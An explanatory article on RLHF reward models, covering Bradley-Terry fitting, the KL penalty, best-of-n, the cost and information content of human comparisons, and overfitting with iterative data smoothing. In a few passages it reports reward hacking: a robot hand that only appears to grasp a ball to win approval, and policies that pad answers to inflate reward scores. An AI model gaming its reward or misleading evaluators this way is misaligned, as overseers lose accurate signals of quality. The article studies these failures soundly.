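# Reward-model overfitting and the cost of human preference data in RLHF

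## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarizing text, and then on following general instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's ideas to earlier work in economics, philosophy and optimal control.

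RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A language model fresh from pretraining has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of web text, which is different from helping the person who typed the prompt. People do write good answers for it to imitate, but this is slow. Lambert's core intuition for also collecting comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But comparisons still cost money and people disagree, so the reward model learns from a small and noisy sample. That reward model then provides the signal for everything the language model learns afterwards.

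### The pipeline

The standard example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Most later RLHF methods build on its training steps.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model more or less follows instructions, and every later step starts from it.

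For each of about 33,000 prompts, the team then sampled between 4 and 9 answers and asked a labeller to rank them. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one prompt yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, so 36 of them carry much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts would. Each comparison also records only which answer the labeller preferred, and both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out.

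Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model by taking a fine-tuned language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the model's score for a prompt and a complete answer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

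The final stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model gives the whole answer one score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts the policy's probabilities, in small steps, towards answers that scored well. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. Using a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons to score any number of new answers makes RLHF affordable but also fragile.

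Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the newest policy's outputs, fitting a new reward model and training again. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, alternating between collecting large batches of labels and retraining. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used outputs from the supervised model, and only some used outputs from policies trained with PPO.

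It worked well. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Current recipes have more stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, uses supervised fine-tuning, then training on about a million preference pairs, then a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward. By 2026 developers were running many rounds, or training separate specialist models and merging them into one. They still use comparisons for what a program cannot check, such as tone, clarity or which of two poems is better.

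### From choices to scores

Labellers hand over choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

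If the gap is 1, then $P = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose A. If the gap is 0, it predicts that 50 will.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

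averaged over all comparisons. This is the ordinary loss of logistic regression. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, make the link exact: if the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, then fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

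Some values show how the loss behaves. The gap here is the score of A minus the score of B.

| Reward gap | Predicted chance that people choose A | Loss if the labeller chose A | Loss if the labeller chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is near zero when the reward model confidently predicts the human label. When a confident prediction contradicts the label, the loss is large and changes the model's parameters substantially. This is useful if the model was wrong, but if the labeller chose the wrong response by mistake, it trains the model toward that mistake.

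The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a raw score has no meaning by itself. Developers therefore have to set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Giving each answer a single score also assumes that people's preferences form a consistent ranking. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that, because the three score differences must add up to zero and so can't all be positive. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert lists consistent ranking among several assumptions that real preferences break: they also shift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and mix helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one verdict. The Bradley-Terry model has lasted because it worked in early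 RLHF, and in *Lecture 2* Lambert recommends treating it as a useful approximation.

### The penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy for the highest possible score. In practice developers usually maximise something more cautious:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model it started from (normally the supervised model), and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the policy, subtract the reference model's log-probability for each answer from the policy's, and average the differences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient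 $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse into one way of answering, and it stops the policy from producing answers too unlike those in the reward model's training data. The second reason matters more here because the reward model learns to score answers from human comparisons, and no comparisons support its scores for kinds of answers that labellers never saw.

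The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward model overrates one answer by 1, that answer gets about 2.7 times the weight it should have relative to the others at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the weaker the penalty, the more a small error in the score matters.

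Developers set the strength of the penalty by judgment and tuning. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the first RLHF work on language models picked a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ automatically to hit it, and that developers later switched to a small fixed value. Some 2026 recipes for agentic models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. But those recipes rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so they are weak evidence that omitting the penalty is safe with a reward model trained on a few thousand human choices.

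Developers can also collect on-policy data, which are comparisons of answers written by the model being trained or by a close predecessor. These comparisons help because each model family has its own writing patterns, and a reward model is more reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ is a much simpler way to use a reward model, with no reinforcement learning. It samples $n$ answers from the starting model, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It takes $n$ times as much computing per answer, but it is easy to run and hard to get wrong, so researchers constantly use it to test reward models.

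Picking the best of several answers also moves the distribution away from the starting model, although no weights change. The standard formula for the distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from single sampling, let $u$, between 0 and 1, be an answer's position when all possible answers are ranked from lowest to highest reward. A single random sample has a uniform $u$, while the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, which puts more weight near 1. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density, which equals $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

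For $n = 16$, the formula for KL divergence from the starting model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats. The divergence then grows slowly, reaching about 6 nats at 1,000 samples and about 10 at 60,000, so best-of-$n$ stays near the starting model even when $n$ is very large.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which papers had quoted for years as an equality, is an upper bound. The derivation in effect assumes that answers never repeat. In their counterexample, a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, so the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The bound is nearly exact when a repeat among the $n$ samples is unlikely, which should hold for most long answers. Recent theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), treats the formula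 as an upper bound.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Testing whether training against a reward model improves answers requires measuring their true quality at many points during training and for many reward models. Using human judges for this quickly becomes unaffordable. Estimating a single win rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 comparisons, so measuring it at twenty points during training would take about 48,000.

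Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the human labellers. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which were held back for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels, then optimised policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$. Because a gold score costs almost nothing, they could see at every step how the proxy and gold scores diverged. Much of what researchers know about the effect of scarce comparisons comes from experiments of this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this design as the closest precedent for its own.

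The design leaves out much of what makes human preferences difficult to model. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, because they found that labels drawn at random gave noisier results. Real labellers disagree with each other and with themselves. The gold and proxy models are also both built on GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. A small network can probably imitate a larger one of the same kind more easily than it can imitate many different people.

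The largest omission in experiments with gold and proxy reward models is the difference between what people choose and what they want. In an early robotics experiment, a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the people watching approved. A gold reward model can't reveal a failure like that, because whatever it scores highly is good by definition. These experiments can measure how badly a reward model copies its labels, but not whether the labels were right.

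### Where error enters

Answer length illustrates the different possible errors well, because errors involving length can arise in the labels, in the reward model's fit to them, or during policy optimisation.

If hurried labellers choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, their labels are wrong, and a reward model that fits them perfectly will give padded answers higher scores. More comparisons from the same labellers will only reinforce this error.

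Suppose the labellers judge well, but in their small sample the better answer happens to be the longer one nearly every time. The reward model can then fit the labels by scoring answers on length alone. This error comes from overfitting, and more comparisons would correct it, especially ones that include long, bad answers.

Suppose longer answers really are better, across every length in the training data. A reward model that favours length then scores the answers it was trained on accurately. But the policy, rewarded for length, starts to write answers three times as long as any of those, and the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. Gao and colleagues use this case to illustrate how a reward model fails outside its training distribution. In other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. The harm depends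 on how far the optimisation goes, which is why the KL divergence matters so much.

Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. This detects a bad fit but not bad labels, because the same people labelled the held-back comparisons. It also doesn't detect errors that appear when a new policy is optimised against the reward model, because the held-back answers came from the old policy. Finding those errors requires fresh judgements of the new policy's answers.

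## What a human comparison costs and how much it tells

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) looked for ways to use fewer human comparisons and assumed that each new one takes five minutes. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours, or just over four years of full-time work for one person. The assumption fits the thousands of labeller hours that Stiennon and colleagues reported for a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons, which would take about 5,400 hours at five minutes each.

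Those labellers worked slowly by design. Before comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, they wrote down their interpretation of each summary without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Gleave and Irving recount that in an earlier project, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the first sentences of the article. Ziegler's team thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copied sentences because they were easy to recognise as accurate.

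Collecting comparisons also takes up the researchers' own time. Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves, then wrote instructions and put new labellers through a paid training round. They kept only those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement. They then drew 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure disagreement. They also ran a chat room and office hours, and fired the weakest performers.

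### Buying from a vendor

Many developers pay a data company to organise all this. Lambert describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor first agree on long, detailed instructions. The first batches are mostly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of them for poor quality than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the contract still continues, and the buyer keeps paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

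Scheduling is also difficult because vendors book their workers weeks or months ahead, while buyers want on-policy data, which lose value as the model changes. Lambert adds that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used.

Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons the $500,000 contract covered, so the price per comparison can't be calculated from it, and calls this one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Wages allow a rough estimate. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, mentions an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys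 $400 an hour.

Clients also pay the vendor's margin on top of the wage. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. A client therefore pays about one and a half times the wage. At that rate, a five-minute comparison would cost the client about $5.60 for the copywriter and $50 for the attorney, and $500,000 would buy about 89,000 copywriter comparisons or 10,000 attorney comparisons. If three people judge every pair, the same budget covers a third as many pairs. These figures are calculated from advertised wages, and a lawyer checking a long legal answer would surely need more than five minutes.

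### How many comparisons developers have collected

| Dataset | Year | Size | What one item is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | A pair of summaries, usually with one label |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | 33,207 | A training prompt with 4 to 9 ranked answers |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 2022 | about 118,000 | One choice within a conversation |
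| Anthropic, harmlessness | 2022 | about 44,000 | One choice within a conversation |
| Meta, for Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | A pair of answers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA | 2024 | 9,125 | A pair that 3 to 5 people judged |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA | 2025 | 40,476 | A pair that 3 to 5 people judged |

The rows count different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The first row is also uncertain, because Gleave and Irving count 92,858 comparisons in the training split of the same summarization data and about 84,000 more for validation and testing.

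InstructGPT's rankings produce somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million correlated pairs. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits of information, even if the labeller never errs, because that is enough to identify one of the $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders.

The Anthropic figures come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, so a typical conversation supplied about four comparisons on a single topic. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic vetted workers by the quality of their writing, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and never filtered them by how they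 labelled.

NVIDIA paid for more judgements per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Each pair received three to five independent judgements, and the team kept the three that agreed most closely. The 40,476 items therefore required at least 121,000 judgements.

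Except for Llama 2's, which came from a company with a very large budget, these datasets are small, and the open ones have not grown much. According to Lambert, in 2026 the two HelpSteer sets were still the largest recent human preference data released for models, and no open model had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

### How much one label tells

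A label that always picked the better answer would carry one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Real labels carry less, and how often labellers agree gives an estimate of how much less. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

Suppose that each labeller picks the better answer with probability $p$, independently of the others and equally often on every pair. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for an agreement rate $a$:

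$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = a \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.726$ this gives $p \approx 0.84$, so about one label in six is wrong. If either answer was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the information in a label is one bit minus the doubt that remains after seeing it:

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation for other reported rates gives the following. Where researchers and labellers are compared, it treats both as equally reliable.

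| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Reliability $p$ | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Stiennon's researchers and labellers, weakest labellers on the hardest pairs | 65% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| InstructGPT's training labellers | 72.6% | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers | 77.3% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Stiennon's researchers and labellers, best labellers on the easiest pairs | 85% | 0.92 | 0.59 |

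At five minutes per comparison and 0.36 bits per label, each bit takes 14 minutes of work. Stiennon's labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, so their 64,832 comparisons carry about 22,000 bits. That is less than three kilobytes, or roughly a page of plain text. The team used these comparisons to fit reward models with up to 13 billion parameters. This can work only because the network has already learned a great deal about language in pretraining, so training on the labels only has to adjust it.

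The figure of 0.36 could be off because it assumes that all comparisons are equally noisy, which is false. Stiennon and colleagues saw agreement range from 65% to 85% depending on the labeller and the pair. The Bradley-Terry model also contradicts the assumption, since it makes a "wrong" choice less likely as the gap in reward grows.

In the most unequal case that still produces 72.6% agreement, everyone picks the obviously better answer on 45% of pairs and guesses on the other 55%. Someone who knew which pairs were obvious would get 0.45 bits per label on average, while someone who didn't would have to treat every label as 72.6% reliable and would get only 0.15. Any other mixture falls between those two values, as long as no label is worse than a guess.

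A result from Stiennon and colleagues suggests the true figure is nearer the middle. When they took the majority of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Equal noise predicts a rise to 78%, while the extreme mixture predicts no rise, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess. So 0.36 bits looks like a fair average for this kind of data, although it describes few individual pairs well.

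The errors aren't independent either. Labellers can agree because they made the same mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, because few of them checked the links. The formula counts such agreement as reliability, so the true information about quality may be lower than any figure in the table. Agreement is also a doubtful guide to skill. InstructGPT's held-out labellers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did.

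Reward models trained on some labellers' choices can predict other labellers' choices almost as well. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by people in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. This suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the labellers rather than specific to the training groups.

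A buyer with a fixed budget must choose between more pairs and more labels per pair. Under equal noise at $p = 0.84$, three labels on one pair give about 0.70 bits, while one label on each of three pairs gives 1.07. This favours new pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label for each comparison. They also found that discarding labels generally made the reward model less accurate, even when they dropped only those the labellers were unsure of.

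Wang and colleagues instead collected several judgements for each pair, discarded outliers, and removed pairs on which even the three closest judgements differed widely. They reported a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they computed it after this filtering, so it isn't comparable to InstructGPT's 72.6%. Repeated labels also show which pairs people really disagree about, a benefit that the bit count doesn't include.

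Developers also discard some of what labellers tell them. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred a reply, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Preference strength is hard to use anyway, because ratings can vary between vendors. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while ratings from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that either the vendors' training or easier prompts explain the gap.

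### What developers were buying in 2025 and 2026

Spending on human data rose steeply in these years. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information reported on in July and 茄子 summarises. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, so they spent about $560 million on human data from Mercor alone in six months, and Mercor is one of several suppliers. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day by its own account, as relayed in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In November, its chief executive announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) gives the plans for the funding.

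Much of this money no longer buys comparisons. According to a feature on 凤凰网, this is because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable enough for real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write criteria for checking answers in other fields. These professionals mainly write rubrics, each a detailed list of what a good answer to one prompt must contain. They also write model answers and "stumpers", which are requests that current models fail.

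A rubric costs far more than a comparison. One retail expert had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. At $45 an hour, even the shortest allowance comes to about $160 in wages, against $3.75 for a five-minute comparison. But a grader can apply a rubric to every answer a policy writes to the prompt it was written for, whereas a comparison judges only two answers. The rubric doesn't help with other prompts, though, while a reward model is supposed to work on those too.

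Training environments are simulated workplaces in which a model carries out a task and a program or rubric checks the result. To build some of them, Mercor gives teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers their own email, calendar and chat, and has them role-play a business project and produce a hundred or more files. A second team then uses the files to write tasks that the model fails. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs such environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Some researchers expect environments to replace some human feedback. Mercor, which makes its money from human experts, maintains that they remain irreplaceable in fields such as law.

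Chinese developers have followed. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a repost from the WeChat account 硅星人Pro, cites people in the industry who put the price of one record of a user's actions at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and that of a complete record of a piece of work at about 10,000 yuan. These prices are for demonstrations of behaviour, so they are of little use for estimating what a comparison costs. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win new clients, including Chinese model developers.

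The reported revenues don't separate comparisons from rubrics and environments, so it is unclear how far comparisons have shrunk as a share of the total. They have not disappeared, since one of the Mercor projects in the 凤凰网 feature had workers score real users' conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

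The newer products have the same quality problems as the old ones. When the retail expert's time limit fell, she turned off the monitoring software and used chatbots to help write tasks that were meant to be too hard for chatbots, so the client paid human-expert rates for partly machine-made data. Automatic checks can also be wrong. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks graded by automated tests, and an audit of 138 of its tasks found serious faults in 59.4%. Buyers have begun to train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and to blacklist suppliers whose data is bad.

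## When the reward model overfits its training comparisons

A reward model overfits when further training improves its fit to the comparisons it has seen but worsens its predictions of comparisons on new prompts from the same pool, with answers by the same models and choices by the same labellers. Developers detect overfitting by tracking the Bradley-Terry loss on the training comparisons and on a held-out set. Some difference between the two losses is normal, but a held-out loss that starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling is a sign of overfitting.

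Accuracy can miss overfitting because it depends only on which answer scored higher, while the loss also depends on how much higher. Suppose the labels pick the better answer 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's roughly did, and a reward model has memorised every training label, including the mistakes. Suppose it still ranks every new pair correctly, always with the same gap between the two scores.

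| Reward gap | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 84% |
| 1.66 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 84% |

The held-out loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.84/0.16) \approx 1.66$, where the model's confidence matches the reliability of the labels. Beyond a gap of about 4.2, the loss exceeds 0.69, which is the loss of a model that assigns every pair a probability of 0.5, even though the overconfident model ranks every pair correctly. Real reward models are more complicated, but they can fail in the same way. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

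### Overfitting within one pass

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward model tended to overfit after one epoch (one pass through the data). When they split each ranking into pairs and shuffled all the pairs together, it overfitted within the first pass. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. After shuffling, the model can be trained on that answer in up to eight separate updates, so one pass behaves more like several.

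Ouyang and colleagues stopped the overfitting by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. The model scores each of the nine answers once, computes the loss on all 36 pairs from those scores, and makes one update. This also took much less computation. They report "much improved" held-out accuracy and loss, but give no figures. Since the change kept every label, the overfitting had come from the way training reused the labels.

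Longer training can still help after held-out loss starts to rise. InstructGPT's supervised model also overfitted after one epoch by this measure, but OpenAI trained it for 16 because longer training improved both its reward-model scores and its human ratings. The case for stopping is stronger with a reward model, because the policy is trained directly on its scores, including any that are inflated.

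### Why the fit runs away

Consider a pair of answers that people have compared once, and let $d$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the other. The loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dd}\big[-\log \sigma(d)\big] = -\,\sigma(-d)$$

which is negative for every $d$. Whatever the gap is, a larger one gives a lower loss, so there is no finite minimum and the fitted gap grows for as long as training continues. The growth does slow down. If gradient descent can move the gap freely, then $d$ increases roughly as the logarithm of training time, and each extra point of gap multiplies the total training needed by about 2.7. A few epochs therefore produce an inflated gap, and only endless training would produce an infinite one.

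Disagreement among labelers would stop the gap between the two responses' rewards from growing. If four people compare the pair and three choose A, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. But most projects collect only one label per pair, so there is no disagreement to limit the gap.

A soft label has the same effect as disagreement. Replace the label 1 with 0.9, so that the loss becomes $-0.9\log\sigma(d) - 0.1\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.9$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, or

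$$d = \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \log 9 \approx 2.2$$

Training with a label of 0.9 moves the reward gap between the two answers toward 2.2, whether the gap starts above or below that value. The drawback is that every pair gets the same target. If 99 people in 100 would prefer one answer, the gap should be about 4.6, more than twice the target.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that a single comparison can make a reward model prefer a worse answer. They reduce RLHF to a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem with a few fixed options, each with its own freely adjustable score. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison favours the third answer with probability 0.27. When it does, the third answer's fitted reward grows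 without bound relative to the first's, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward picks the third answer, whose true reward is 0.

They also prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the held-out loss exceeds the best possible by an arbitrarily large amount. The 0.09 comes from multiplying the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once, about 0.37, by the chance that its one label is wrong. In the proof, the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If its frequency stayed fixed, the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones with more data.

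Language data resemble the bad case because almost every pair of answers is unique. But a network shares parameters between pairs, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers, and correct labels elsewhere can outweigh a wrong one. A real reward model resembles the bandit more closely if it has enough capacity to memorise exceptions, as a model with billions of parameters trained on a few tens of thousands of comparisons usually does.

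The bandit example also suggests why stopping early works. Starting from equal scores, one gradient step gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-answer example, the first answer has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has at most one more, so the single wrong label does no harm. This rule is crude, though, because an answer that won 60 of 100 comparisons (a net of 20 wins) would outrank one that won all 10 of its comparisons (a net of 10).

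### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues wanted to train for longer than one epoch without the runaway. Their algorithm, also called iterative data smoothing, lets the labels soften as training proceeds:

1. Start with the human labels, $y = 1$ if the labeller chose answer A and $y = 0$ if the labeller chose B.
2. Train the reward model on the current labels, with step size $\alpha$.
3. Replace each label with a blend of its old value and the model's prediction: $y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$.
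4. Repeat from step 2 until the model stops changing.

(This $\beta$ is a step size, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) With $\beta = 0.7$, if the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the new label is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$. The next round of training then pulls the reward gap towards $\log(0.72/0.28) \approx 0.94$ instead of towards infinity.

The method depends on how quickly the reward changes relative to the labels. Common comparisons change the reward quickly, so the reward gap reaches the value the data support before the labels have changed much. If a comparison is rare, the reward changes so slowly that the label moves towards the model's initial prediction of one half first, and the gap stays near zero.

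The end of the race can be worked out for one pair taken on its own. Let $f$ be the share of people who chose A, and let $\rho$ be the speed of the reward gap divided by the speed of the labels, which is proportional to the number of comparisons. The difference between the average label and the prediction drives both updates, so the gap gains $\rho$ times whatever the average label loses. Both stop when they meet, at

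$$d = \rho\,\big(f - \sigma(d)\big)$$

If one comparison has $\rho = 0.1$, the gap for a pair compared once settles at about 0.05. If a pair is compared 1,000 times, with A chosen 73% of the time, the gap settles at 0.95, close to its true value of 1.

Zhu and colleagues give a more pessimistic proof about long training. It concludes that the algorithm can settle only where all answers get the same reward, so training for too long would erase everything the model had learned. But the proof uses a single label for each pair of answers and reverses it for comparisons that went the other way. The algorithm as they state it updates each comparison's label separately, so the conclusion doesn't follow for it. They also tried a variant that weights each comparison by the model's confidence and can settle at the true rewards. In preliminary experiments it performed worse and overfitted. They take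 this as a sign that long-run theory is a poor guide when a model has more parameters than samples.

For their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They replaced human labels with labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, so the labels were noisy, unlike those in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With ordinary training, the held-out loss began to rise after one or two epochs, while with smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off.

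They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the version of each reward model with the lowest held-out loss. The policy's true reward declined within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept growing with the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar loss and accuracy, yet the policies still ended up with clearly different true rewards, so small differences between reward models on a held-out set can hide large differences between the policies trained against them.

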